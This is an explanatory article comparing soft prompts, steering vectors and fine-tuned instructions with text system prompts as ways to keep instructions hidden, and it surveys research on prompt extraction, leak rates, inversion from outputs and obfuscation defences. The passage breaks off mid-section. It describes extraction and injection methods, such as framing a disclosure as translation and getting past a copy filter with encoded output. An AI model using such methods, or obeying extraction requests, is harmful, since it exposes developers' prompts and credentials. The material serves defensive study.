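# Soft prompts, steering vectors and fine-tuned instructions as alternatives to text system prompts

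## What is a system prompt, and where else can an instruction be stored?

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a user's message to tell a language model how to behave. The developer of a cooking website might write: "Answer only questions about cooking. Keep answers short." The user usually doesn't see these instructions, but the model processes them before the user's question, and its answer depends on them. Real system prompts can run to thousands of words, covering tone, forbidden topics, facts about the company, and the software tools the model may use.

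Usually, a provider such as OpenAI or Google trains the model and runs it on its own servers, a developer builds an application on top of the model, and users talk to the application. Developers often want to hide their instructions from users, but users can often make the model repeat them.

An instruction can also be stored in a form other than text. A developer can feed the model learned input vectors (a soft prompt), add a vector to its internal computation (a steering vector), or train the behaviour into the model (a fine-tuned instruction). Researchers developed these methods mainly to control models with less compute or more precision. As a side effect, the input no longer contains a sentence for the model to repeat, which matters to anyone who wants to keep a prompt secret.

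### From text to the next token

A language model computes with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each one with an integer from a fixed vocabulary. With a typical tokenizer, the cooking instruction becomes ten tokens, one for each of its eight words and two full stops. The software then joins the instruction and the user's message into one sequence, separated only by special marker tokens. The model gives the developer's words priority only to the extent that it was trained to.

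Next, the model looks up each integer in a table to get the token's embedding, which is a list of numbers, or vector. In Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta that researchers often use, each embedding has 4,096 numbers. The ten-token instruction becomes ten vectors.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3 8B. This design is the transformer, and nearly all current language models use some version of it. Each layer does two things. An attention step computes, for every position in the sequence, a weighted mixture of information from that position and the ones before it. A feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds both results to what was already there:

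h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the vector at position i after layer l, a is the contribution of attention, and m is the contribution of the feed-forward step. The vectors h are the model's activations. Because attention draws on earlier positions, information from "only questions about cooking" spreads into the activations at the user's tokens, and from there to the position where the answer begins. By the middle layers, the activation at that position reflects both the instruction and the question.

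After the last layer, the model turns the final position's activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that they add up to 1. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

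Suppose the user asks about a chess opening. The cooking instruction works by making tokens that begin a refusal more likely and tokens that begin an answer about chess less likely. Any other change to the computation that shifts the probabilities in the same way will produce the same behaviour, whether or not it involves words.

### Four places to store an instruction

The computation offers four points at which a developer can make such a change:

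- Text tokens: the developer writes the instruction in words, and the model looks up their embeddings. This is a text prompt, which papers also call a hard prompt.
- Input vectors: the developer supplies learned vectors in the positions where token embeddings would go. This is a soft prompt.
- Activations: the software running the model adds a fixed vector to the activations at one or more layers, often in the middle of the stack. This is a steering vector.
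- Weights: training changes the numbers in the model's own matrices, so that the behaviour appears with no instruction in the input. This is a fine-tuned instruction.

A soft prompt enters the model as vectors instead of text. According to NVIDIA's description of its Dynamo serving software, a text prompt goes through the tokenizer and the embedding layer before it reaches the transformer, while vectors from outside bypass both. This gives a soft prompt a wider range of possible inputs. In a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 4,096-dimensional embeddings, a text prompt can put only 128,000 different vectors at each position, while a soft prompt can use any point in the 4,096-dimensional space, including points that match no word.

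The methods also differ greatly in how many numbers they need. For a model with 4,096-dimensional embeddings, the count is as follows (the last column assumes 16 bits per number, or 17 bits for a token's integer):

| Method | What the developer stores | Numbers | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | 10 tokens | 10 integers | 21 bytes |
| Soft prompt | 10 vectors of 4,096 | 40,960 | 82 kilobytes |
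| Steering vector | 1 vector of 4,096, at one layer | 4,096 | 8 kilobytes |
| LoRA adapter | 64 pairs of thin matrices | 4,194,304 | 8 megabytes |

The 4.2 million in the table's last row is the size of a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra matrices that developers commonly train because retraining all of a model's weights is expensive. LoRA leaves an original matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it, giving W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers. Adapting two such matrices in each of 32 layers gives the 4.2 million. Developers can choose a larger adapter, which Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* says can learn more complex tasks but needs more data and longer training.

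These counts measure storage and are a poor guide to strength. A single steering vector can change a whole answer, because the software can add it again at every token. Extra numbers do seem to help a prompt improve with more training examples, though. *Vector Prompt Interfaces Should Be Exposed to Enable Customization* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts for Llama 3 8B on SST-5, a test in which the model grades the sentiment of sentences. With more training examples, text prompts optimised by a program improved at first and then levelled off, while soft prompts kept improving over the whole range. The researchers attribute the difference to the limits of text as a medium, which is plausible, but they tested one task on one small model.

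### Hiding the words, hiding the behaviour and enforcing the rule

A developer who wants to "protect" a system prompt may have any of three goals, and achieving one does not achieve the others.

Hiding the wording means keeping a user from obtaining the two sentences about cooking. Soft prompts, steering vectors and fine-tuned instructions serve this goal more directly than any other.

It is much harder to hide the behaviour, so that a user cannot find out that the assistant sticks to cooking. Anyone who asks about chess and gets a refusal has learned most of the rule. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from a non-profit organisation for software security, says that even without the exact wording of a text prompt, attackers will almost certainly work out many of its restrictions by using the application and watching the results. The same is true of an instruction in vectors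 or weights, because it is meant to produce the same visible behaviour. A rule that applies only in rare cases is easier to conceal. If an assistant favours one brand of knife only when a user mentions sushi, most users will never see this happen.

Enforcing the rule means that a user cannot get the assistant to talk about chess, however hard they try. Keeping the prompt secret does little to achieve this. OWASP gives the example of a banking chatbot whose system prompt limits transactions to $5,000 a day. If only the prompt imposes the limit, a customer can exceed it by persuading the model to ignore it, whether or not they have read the prompt. OWASP advises developers to enforce such limits in ordinary software outside the model, where the check gives the same result every time and an auditor can inspect it. It also advises them to keep passwords and other credentials out of the prompt,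 and to treat the prompt as neither a secret nor a security control.

Under that advice, an application should stay safe even if its prompt leaks, but some developers still want to hide the prompt to stop competitors from copying their work. Hiding the wording gives them some protection even if the behaviour remains visible, although a competitor may be able to imitate the behaviour without the words.

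The first and last of these goals correspond to two kinds of attack. Prompt extraction gets a system to reveal its hidden instructions. Prompt injection makes a model follow someone else's instructions instead of the developer's, and those instructions can come from the user or from a document or web page that the model processes. Either attack can succeed without the other. A user might obtain the full text of the cooking prompt while the assistant still refuses to discuss chess, or get a long answer about chess without learning any of the prompt. A test of extraction alone therefore doesn't measure resistance to injection. Attackers can also combine the two, as in an OWASP scenario where an attacker extracts a prompt that forbids offensive content, external links and code execution, then uses injection to get around those rules and run code.

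The attacker's access also matters. Ordinary users have black-box access, meaning they can send messages and read the answers. Someone who runs the model or has stolen its files has white-box access and can inspect the weights and internal vectors. An attacker with white-box access can read a text prompt directly, but a soft prompt is only a list of numbers, so the attacker would have to reconstruct text from it, a process called inversion.

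Yang and colleagues argue that under black-box access the form of the input makes no fundamental difference to what can leak, because an attacker learns only what appears in the outputs, whether the service accepts words or vectors. They do not offer this as a formal proof, and they concede that one kind of input might let an attacker search more efficiently than another. Efficiency matters in practice because a limit on the number of queries will stop an attack that needs a million of them but not one that needs ten.

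### Who can use each method

Every commercial language model accepts text, so any developer can write a text prompt. The other methods require more access than most customers have.

A developer needs one kind of access to train a soft prompt and another to use it. Training normally requires gradients, which measure how a small change in each input number would change the model's error. Using the soft prompt requires a server that accepts vectors as input. Most commercial services accept only text, and Yang and colleagues at Salesforce wrote their paper to persuade providers to accept vectors too. They point out that a customer could search for good vectors by trial and error, without gradients, but acknowledge that existing methods of this kind generally perform worse. They used gradients to train the soft prompts in their own sentiment test, so the results are an upper limit on what a customer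 without gradients could expect.

IBM was a rare exception among commercial providers because its watsonx.ai platform let customers train a soft prompt, which IBM's *Prompt tuning* calls a "prompt vector", and place it before the input text. IBM deprecated the feature on 19 June 2025 and planned to withdraw it soon, according to its *What's new for watsonx as a Service*.

Developers who run their own servers have more freedom. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, accepts input vectors if the operator enables this option. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes a similar option for the company's NIM servers. The requirements include access to the model's embedding layer or to a compatible embedding model.

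Steering requires the server to change activations while the model is running. Yang and colleagues report that customers typically have no access to weights, gradients or activations. In practice, steering is therefore available only to providers, customers whose provider cooperates, and anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights.

Access to weight training varies by provider, and for closed models it narrowed during 2026. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers, and on 2 July it did the same for customers who had not recently used a fine-tuned model. Its remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI shuts down their base models, and it will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January.

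Anthropic's *Glossary* states that the Claude API does not offer fine-tuning, though interested customers can ask their Anthropic contact about it. Customers could previously fine-tune Claude through Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, in a single region. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, that model became "legacy" on Bedrock on 10 March 2026, which rules out new fine-tuning jobs, and reached the end of its life on 10 September.

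Google still lets Google Cloud customers tune Gemini models on example answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, or by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring function rewards the model's good answers. Google says one benefit is that customers can remove long instructions from their prompts, because shorter prompts cost less to run. Tuning a model to replace those instructions in effect turns them into fine-tuned instructions. The aim is to save money, but it also keeps the instructions secret.

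Models with downloadable weights remain the most flexible choice, because a developer who runs one can use all four methods. Cloud companies also offer training for these models as a paid service. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) lists gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, so developers can fine-tune it through Amazon even as OpenAI closes its own fine-tuning service.

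## How do text system prompts leak?

A user who can only send messages and read answers can learn a text prompt in two ways. They can get the model to copy the prompt into an answer, which gives them the actual words, or they can infer the prompt's contents from the model's ordinary answers. Inference usually gives only an approximation, but it doesn't require the instructions to be text.

### Copying the prompt from the context

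A model can easily copy its system prompt because its attention step can draw on the developer's instructions as well as the user's message. The model attends to a word in the prompt, raises the probability of that word, and then does the same for the next one. Summarising a contract, quoting an email and correcting a program all depend on this ability, so a provider can't remove it without making the model worse at such work. The provider can only train the model to refuse to copy the system prompt. The model then has to recognise every request that would expose the prompt, including requests that look like routine work.

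Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, showed that copying a system prompt takes little effort. They wrote five simple requests, had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more, and tried them on 11 models whose hidden prompts they knew. They counted a prompt as recovered if their best guess contained at least 90% of its tokens in the right order. By that standard, they recovered between 68% and 95% of the prompts, depending on the model, and attacking GPT-4 cost less than a dollar per prompt.

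A real attacker has no copy of the prompt to check a guess against, so the researchers trained a second model to compare the target model's answers to different requests. If several requests produce the same text, the target is probably copying it from the prompt rather than making it up. For most of the target models, more than 90% of the guesses this check rated near-certain were correct.

The researchers also tested a filter that returned an empty answer whenever five consecutive words matched the prompt. It completely stopped plain copying on GPT-4 and two other models. They then asked for the prompt in an altered form that they could convert back. This recovered almost nothing from the small Alpaca 7B, but it recovered 68% to 80% of the prompts from Llama 2 70B. The filter failed on the model that was better at transforming text, and current models are far better at this than Llama 2.

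### How often prompts leak

Yang, Zeng and colleagues studied 1,200 public applications in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (June 2026). They chose 200 from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and the agent platforms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. In total, 1,064 applications leaked their system prompts, with rates between 81% and 93.5% on each platform.

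The applications don't publish their prompts, so the researchers had to check whether each apparent leak was real or made up by the model. Where they could contact the developer, they asked for confirmation. Otherwise, they sent the same query ten times and looked for the same content in at least seven answers. Two researchers then reviewed the logs separately, and both had to agree. This method is less reliable than a developer's confirmation because a model can invent the same plausible prompt repeatedly, so the count may include some false leaks.

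About 52% of the leaking applications told the model not to disclose its prompt. This is clear evidence that such instructions often fail, though they may still prevent some leaks. To find out, the researchers would need to know how many of the 136 applications that didn't leak had the same kind of instruction, but they couldn't see those prompts.

Every leaked prompt revealed enough of the application's rules to help someone copy the application. Only 2.9% included personal details of the developer, and 1.6% included credentials or similar access details. One popular travel-planning application had its key for a mapping service in the prompt, and the developer cancelled the key after hearing from the researchers. Alibaba and Baidu classified the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities.

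*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) reports an audit called NEVAN, which tested models rather than finished applications. It covered all 363 text models listed on 6 October 2026 by OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many companies. Each model was given a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent, directed by a researcher, then tried to get the code. It succeeded with 296 models, which is 82% of the list and 86% of the models it could test. It failed with 50, and the other 17 were unusable for the test.

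In 239 of the 296 cases, the successful request presented the disclosure as routine text work, such as translating, paraphrasing or reformatting. Only three models first revealed the code in response to a request for a word-for-word copy. These counts partly reflect the order of the attempts, since the agent tried translation early and stopped testing each model once it had the code. They still fit the argument about copying, because most models leaked the code by using abilities that ordinary users need.

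The models that did not reveal the code included the newest ones from Anthropic and OpenAI on the list, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 family. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 revealed it. Progress has not been steady, though. The original GPT-5 did not reveal the code, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did.

A capture in this audit means that a model output the code at least once, and so put a user's request above the developer's instruction. It doesn't show that the model leaks reliably, would reveal its whole prompt or would produce harmful content. A model might also guard a password or a patient record more carefully than a meaningless code. A model that never output the code has resisted only the techniques that the agent tried. The researchers counted only exact copies of the code, so their figures leave out partial and encoded leaks.

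In a 2025 study cited by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, Ogundoyin and colleagues found that 92.2% of 14,904 custom versions of ChatGPT were vulnerable to prompt extraction.

### Why "do not reveal this" fails

A controlled test from January 2026 gives a better idea of how much a defensive instruction helps. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, placed known system prompts in four leading models and compared three conditions. The first had no defence, the second had a simple instruction not to reveal the prompt, and the third had a long instruction that described the known classes of attack and how to respond to them. The scores show how close in meaning the extracted text was to the real prompt, with 1 as the maximum:

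| Model | No defence | Simple instruction | Attack-informed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The simple instruction lowered the average similarity score by 6.0%, though Claude's score rose slightly. The attack-informed instruction lowered the average by 18.4%. Even unrelated texts can score above zero, so these percentages don't translate directly into the share of the prompt that stayed secret.

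Zheng and colleagues also report success on all 41 commercial models they attacked with an AI coding agent, but this result is weaker. They had no access to most of the real prompts, so they counted an extraction as successful if different attempts gave similar answers. A model that consistently makes up the same description of itself would pass this test. By their classification, 68% of the results contained only a basic identity and generic guidelines, and 11 of the 41 models named the wrong developer. The method has some support, however, because its result for Grok closely matched the prompt xAI had published.

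The researchers divide extraction techniques into two classes. Structural techniques use formats or framings that the model's refusal training did not cover. Persuasive techniques exploit the conflict between the model's training to be helpful and its instruction to keep the prompt secret. Neither has to look like an attack, and a prompt injection detector flagged only 38.3% of Yang and colleagues' extraction queries.

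The same team looked for an explanation inside the model. To generate a token, the model computes an attention score for every earlier token:

score(i) = q · k(i) / √d

Here q is a vector computed at the current position, k(i) is a vector computed for earlier token i, and d is the number of entries in each. Softmax turns the scores into weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes. The weights sum to 1, so more weight on the user's request leaves less for the other tokens, including an instruction not to disclose the prompt.

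Suppose that the model is about to start its answer and that there are ten earlier tokens. One token from the defensive instruction has a score of 1, one from the user's request has a score of 2, and the other eight have scores of −2. Raising e to the power of each score gives 2.72 for the instruction, 7.39 for the request, and about 0.135 for each of the others, or 1.08 for all eight. The total is 11.19. Dividing by this total gives:

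- the user's request: 7.39 / 11.19 = 66%
- the defensive instruction: 2.72 / 11.19 = 24%
- the other eight tokens together: 1.08 / 11.19 = 10%

A token that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times as much attention. The ratio is always e raised to the difference in their scores, so a three-point lead would give about 20 times as much.

Yang and colleagues measured attention in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 10 system prompts, 200 extraction queries and 100 versions of the defensive instruction. They compared the average attention to the instruction's tokens with that to the query's tokens. In successful attacks, the instruction tended to receive a smaller share, starting with the first token of the answer, a shift they call "attention drift". The two groups of tokens differed almost not at all in the activations, clearly in the attention scores,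 and most after the softmax.

Most scores were negative and contributed little, so the researchers concentrated on the rest and derived an approximation:

attention to query / attention to instruction ≈ e^(μ_q − μ_d) × (n_q ρ_q) / (n_d ρ_d)

For the query (q) and the defensive instruction (d), n is the number of tokens, ρ is the share of tokens with scores of zero or more, and μ is the average of those scores. In Llama 3.1 8B, μ was 0.727 for the query and 0.631 for the instruction, and ρ was 3.583% and 3.314%, respectively. If both have the same number of tokens, the query-to-instruction ratio is e^0.096 × 1.081, or about 1.19. The same calculation gives 1.22 for Llama 2 7B and 1.64 for Mistral 7B.

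These ratios are consistent with the instruction being at a disadvantage, but they are too modest to explain the team's most striking example, in which the instruction received almost no attention. The averages may understate the effect, because a few tokens with very high scores can receive most of the attention weight. A longer user message also increases the ratio.

The evidence is mainly correlational, so low attention to the instruction could accompany a leak without causing it. The team's defence, AREA, is a soft prompt trained partly to raise this attention. It reduces leaks, which gives some support to the idea that low attention causes them.

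### Inferring the prompt from ordinary answers

A user can guess much of the cooking assistant's prompt from its ordinary answers and refusals. Researchers have automated this guessing, called inversion from outputs, by training models to reconstruct a prompt from the outputs it produces. The attacker may need to ask only normal questions, so neither a filter for copied text nor an instruction to refuse suspicious requests offers much protection.

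An early method, logit2text, recovered prompts from the probabilities that a model assigns to every possible next token. In 2024, Collin Zhang, John Morris and Vitaly Shmatikov introduced output2prompt, which needs only the model's text answers. They collected many prompts and the answers each one produced, then trained a separate model to predict the prompt from the answers. It works best with about 64 answers per prompt.

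*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents Inv²A, a method that needs less training data because it reuses the target model. It trains a small encoder to turn the model's answers into a sequence of vectors. These vectors are fed into the target model in place of token embeddings, much like a soft prompt, and the model then writes a reconstruction of the original prompt. The attacker needs the target model's weights, which is realistic if a service runs on an openly available model.

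The researchers compared the methods on 500 system prompts for Llama 2 7B, with eight answers available for each prompt. They measured word overlap with BLEU, which counts matching short sequences of words. BLEU and the score for similarity of meaning both have a maximum of 100.

| Method | What the attacker needs | Word overlap | Similarity of meaning | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logit2text | Next-token probabilities | 9.58 | 67.21 | 0% |
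| output2prompt | Text answers | 21.25 | 91.41 | 0% |
| Inv²A | Text answers and the model's weights | 24.34 | 92.78 | 0.4% |

The best method recovered only two of the 500 prompts exactly, although its reconstructions were usually close in meaning. The test was fairly easy because GPT-3.5 had written all the prompts from descriptions of real applications, and the training and test prompts came from the same collection.

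A method from July 2026 works from a single answer and doesn't need the target model's weights. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to generate text backwards, predicting each token from the ones that follow it. For training text, they had the target model generate a continuation from every token in its vocabulary. They then refined the reverse model on 400 real prompts and their answers. Given an answer, the reverse model predicts the prompt that came before it.

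On 100 short user prompts for Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, this method scored 64.77 out of 100 for exact recovery, and the best version of output2prompt scored 25.44. It is unclear whether the score counts whole prompts or individual tokens, so it may not mean that the method recovered about two thirds of the prompts word for word. Output2prompt scored slightly higher on similarity of meaning. When the answers came from Llama 2 7B, the exact recovery score fell to 17. Suhail and colleagues did not test system prompts, which are usually much longer than the 25 to 30 token prompts in their experiment.

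Length strongly affects how much of a system prompt leaks. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, tested attacks on 150 system prompts, ranging from simple role descriptions of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of more than 4,000. A basic copying attack recovered less as the prompts became longer and more structured. It also did worse when the service hid the model's reasoning and tool calls and showed only the final answer.

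Inference did even worse in this test, which the team published in November 2026. Output2prompt recovered 0.34% of the important terms in the prompts, such as names of tools and constraints, from answers to only four questions. The researchers' own method, which reconstructs the prompt section by section and adapts its queries as it goes, recovered 31%. Inference is therefore a realistic way to learn the general purpose of a short prompt, but it works poorly for obtaining the details of a long one.

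An instruction that shapes a model's behaviour leaves evidence in that behaviour, whether or not it is stored as text. Changing its form can at best prevent people from copying it, and they could still try to infer it.

Inversion may not recover the exact prompt, because different prompts can lead to the same answer. In an example from Ye and colleagues, "3−1" and "1+1" both give 2. The inversion experiments used only text prompts, so their accuracy may not carry over to instructions stored in vectors or weights.

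### Scoring leaks and usefulness

Studies of defences need to measure both how much of a prompt leaks and how well the application still works. Two common scores come from a 2025 paper by Bochuan Cao and colleagues on SysVec, a steering-vector defence. Yang and colleagues used both, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

For the Prompt Leaking Similarity (PLS), the judge rates how similar the text produced by an attack is to the real prompt, looking first for a word-for-word match and then for the same meaning. Scores range from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

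For the Response Utility Score (RUS), the judge receives the real prompt, a user's question and the application's answer. It rates, from 1 (worst) to 10 (best), how relevant the answer is and how well it follows the prompt.

An average PLS can hide a complete leak. If 19 attacks fail with a score of 1 and one recovers the whole prompt with a score of 10, the average is 1.45, which looks almost perfect. The average also depends on which attacks the researchers tried.

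PLS measures similarity but, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, not how useful the leaked text is. A leaked password may be a tiny part of a long prompt and barely affect the score, while a close paraphrase of generic advice can score highly without helping an attacker. PLS also rates one output at a time, so it misses what an attacker could infer by combining many ordinary answers. For soft prompts and steering vectors, a low PLS may therefore show only that the model had no text to copy.

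Automatic similarity scores can also be higher for a text that reverses an instruction's meaning than for one that preserves it. Li and colleagues compared an instruction to read a user's calendar and summarise upcoming events with two other texts. One told the model to refuse each step, and the other expressed the correct meaning in different words and a different format. BLEU gave the reversed instruction 59.11 and the correct paraphrase 2.54. A model acting as judge should detect such a reversal more easily, but the researchers did not test PLS.

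RUS depends heavily on the test questions. A cooking assistant that has lost its rule about refusing other topics will still score well if every question is about cooking. The same problem affects any rule that rarely applies. The score also doesn't compare an answer with the one the original text prompt would have produced, so a changed tone or missing detail may go unnoticed. An RUS below 10 may also have causes other than the defence. In tests by Yang and colleagues, small models that still had their full text prompt, with only a defensive instruction added, scored between 6.64 and 7.64.

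## Can a soft prompt do the work of a text prompt without leaking it?

Researchers developed soft prompts to save storage. Around 2020, adapting a language model to a task usually meant retraining all its weights and keeping a full copy of the model for each task. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, left the weights unchanged and trained a short sequence of vectors placed before the input at every layer. When they used GPT-2 to turn tables of data into sentences, this roughly matched full retraining with only 0.1% as many trained parameters. On news summaries, training the same share of parameters did slightly worse than full retraining, scoring 35.05 against 37.25 for overlap with reference summaries.

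Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, simplified the method by supplying vectors only at the input, which is what people now usually mean by a soft prompt. They tried it on T5, a family of Google models, with eight tests of language understanding. Soft prompts did worse than full retraining on the small models but caught up at 11 billion parameters. At that size, a soft prompt of five vectors contains just 20,480 numbers.

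Both teams trained their vectors on examples with known answers. Neither was trying to replace an existing written instruction or to hide anything.

### Training the vectors

To train a soft prompt, the software places its vectors before the embeddings of a training input and runs the model. It then computes a loss, which is a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the desired answer, and works backwards through the layers to find how each number in the soft prompt affects that loss. In its simplest form, the update is:

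P ← P − η × (gradient of the loss with respect to P)

Here P is the soft prompt and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. If one number in P is 0.20, its gradient is 3 and η is 0.01, the new value is 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.17. The software updates every number in P this way, then moves on to the next batch of examples. Lester and colleagues ran 30,000 steps with 32 examples in each. The model's weights never change, so one copy of the model can be used with many soft prompts.

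Yang and colleagues at Salesforce put 32 trained vectors in front of a sentence and looked at attention in Llama 3 8B to see how the model used them. In the two layers they show, the sentence's tokens attended broadly to the vectors but only sparsely to an optimised text prompt. This comparison is qualitative and covers one task, but it fits the finding that a few vectors can have a large effect.

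### Replacing a written prompt

Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, used this kind of training to hide a system prompt. They looked for a different prompt that produces the same answers as the original but doesn't contain its words. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Collect messages like those that users will send. For each experiment, the researchers took 640 questions, articles or chat conversations from a public dataset and kept another 160 for testing.
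2. Run the model on these messages with the original text prompt and record its answers. Nobody has to write example answers, because the prompted model supplies them.
3. Start a new prompt from random values, so that it initially contains nothing of the original.
4. Run the same model on the same messages with the new prompt, and measure how much its predictions differ from those it made with the original.
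5. Adjust the new prompt to reduce the difference, repeat, and keep the version that works best.

The loss in step 4 is the sum of two terms, cross-entropy and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, added up over all the messages:

cross-entropy = −ln q(t)

KL divergence = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

At each position in an answer, p is the set of next-token probabilities with the original prompt, and q is the set with the new one. The token in the recorded answer is t, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Cross-entropy is low when the new prompt makes the recorded token likely, while KL divergence is low when all tokens, including those the model didn't pick, have similar probabilities under both prompts.

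Suppose the original prompt asks for a pirate accent and the model has only three possible first words. With the original prompt, "Arrr" has a probability of 70%, "Well" 20% and "The" 10%. With the new prompt, the probabilities are 50%, 10% and 40%. If the recorded answer starts with "Arrr", the cross-entropy is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. The KL divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.24. For this one answer, training on cross-entropy alone would move the probability of "Arrr" towards 100%, and training on KL divergence alone would move it to 70%. The sum of the two losses is lowest at 85%.

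The researchers applied the loss to only the first 15 tokens of each answer, five at a time, although their test answers had 125 tokens. Fifteen tokens are enough to establish an accent, but an instruction that affects only the end of an answer, such as "finish with a safety warning", would not directly influence the training.

### Why ordinary tokens gave the prompt away

Pape and colleagues first tried to build the new prompt from ordinary tokens. This would have been more convenient because any service that accepts text could use such a prompt. They started with ten random tokens and used a search algorithm to swap in others that brought the answers closer to the originals.

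The resulting prompts were mostly gibberish, but recognisable words reappeared. The replacement for the pirate prompt included "Speak pirate tone", and the one for a robot style included "Use robotic behavior". The replacements for style prompts scored 0.49 for similarity in meaning to the originals, where 1 is the same meaning, while random tokens scored 0.11.

The team then added a term to the loss that penalised readable text. The prompts became harder to read, but the answers also became less like the originals. Any working replacement has to convey that the model should talk like a pirate, and the ordinary tokens that convey this best are words about pirates. A soft prompt has to convey the same information, but it can use vectors that don't correspond to any word.

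### Do the answers stay the same?

Pape and colleagues reproduced the effect of short prompts well using vectors instead of tokens. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on prompts that combined one of seven styles, including a pirate, a robot and David Attenborough, with an instruction to answer questions or summarise texts. The table compares the answers produced with the vectors to those from the original prompts. Word overlap is the BLEU score, and similarity of meaning has a maximum of 1.

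| Dataset | Overlap: no prompt | Overlap: soft prompt | Overlap: text prompt | Meaning: no prompt | Meaning: soft prompt | Meaning: text prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (questions) | 18.07 | 40.32 | 37.06 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| TriviaQA (questions) | 21.85 | 47.66 | 42.62 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 13.79 | 46.57 | 42.39 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| SAMSum (chats) | 12.23 | 40.14 | 36.73 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

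The researchers ran the text prompt twice and scored the two sets of answers against each other, which gives a realistic target for the soft prompt. That score is below 100 because the model's word choice is partly random.

Oddly, the soft prompts beat this target on all four datasets. Pape and colleagues suggest that this could be chance or that soft prompts may produce more consistent answers. Their scoring method may also have raised the soft prompts' scores, because they checked each version of the prompt on the test messages during training and reported the best value for each measure. The scores for one soft prompt could therefore come from different versions of it, but a developer has to pick a single version. This makes the advantage over the text prompt doubtful, though the gap between the soft prompt and no prompt is much too large to explain this way.

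They also tried a real prompt of about 70 words that had leaked from a custom version of ChatGPT called Manga Miko. The prompt describes a flirtatious anime character. Word overlap was 40.39 with the soft prompt, 36.34 with the original and 28.06 with no prompt. This was again mainly a test of style, because the questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The prompt also includes an instruction to stay "friendly and respectful", which these questions would rarely test.

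### Can users extract it?

To test for leaks, Pape and colleagues used the 105 requests that Zhang and colleagues had written to make models repeat their prompts. Pape's group tried these requests on the longer versions of their own prompts, which contained both a task and a style. The pirate version, for example, was 25 words long.

With the pirate prompt stored as text, an average of 15.5 of the 105 requests recovered every sentence word for word, and 27.25 recovered at least 90% of the tokens in order. None did with the soft prompt, and the result was the same for all seven styles. Lowering the threshold from 90% to 50% produced one match, which the researchers attributed to the word "poetic" in one answer and judged not to be a real leak.

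One of their examples shows why copying fails. When they asked the model to repeat the conversation, it answered in pirate speech that there was nothing to repeat yet, then repeated two lines of dates that Llama's standard template adds to the system prompt as ordinary text. So the model still copied text that came before the user's message, but the soft prompt contained no words to copy.

The same example shows a weakness in the test. The answer was in pirate speech, which told the user the most distinctive part of the prompt, but neither measure counts this as a leak. Nor would either count an answer such as "I'm supposed to sound like a pirate when I reply to questions", although it gives away nearly the whole prompt.

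The results for text prompts also suggest that the measures miss some leaks. The prompt asking for a stutter had the fewest word-for-word matches, at 2.5 out of 105. A model that stutters while repeating its instructions changes the spelling of the words, so it could reveal the whole prompt without producing a match. The researchers also read the outputs, but they didn't report a score for leaks of meaning.

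A model may well be able to describe a soft prompt that it can't quote. The vectors change its activations much as the original instruction did, and a model can sometimes describe what its activations represent. Most of the 105 requests were for repetition, which should be the least effective way to extract a soft prompt.

### An independent test

Yang and colleagues, who measured the leaks in 1,200 applications, tested prompt obfuscation under harder conditions. They used 50 prompts from real-world collections and attacked each model with 200 requests, which included tricks shared online and text optimised by a program to cause leaks. They scored the results with PLS, which also accounts for paraphrases.

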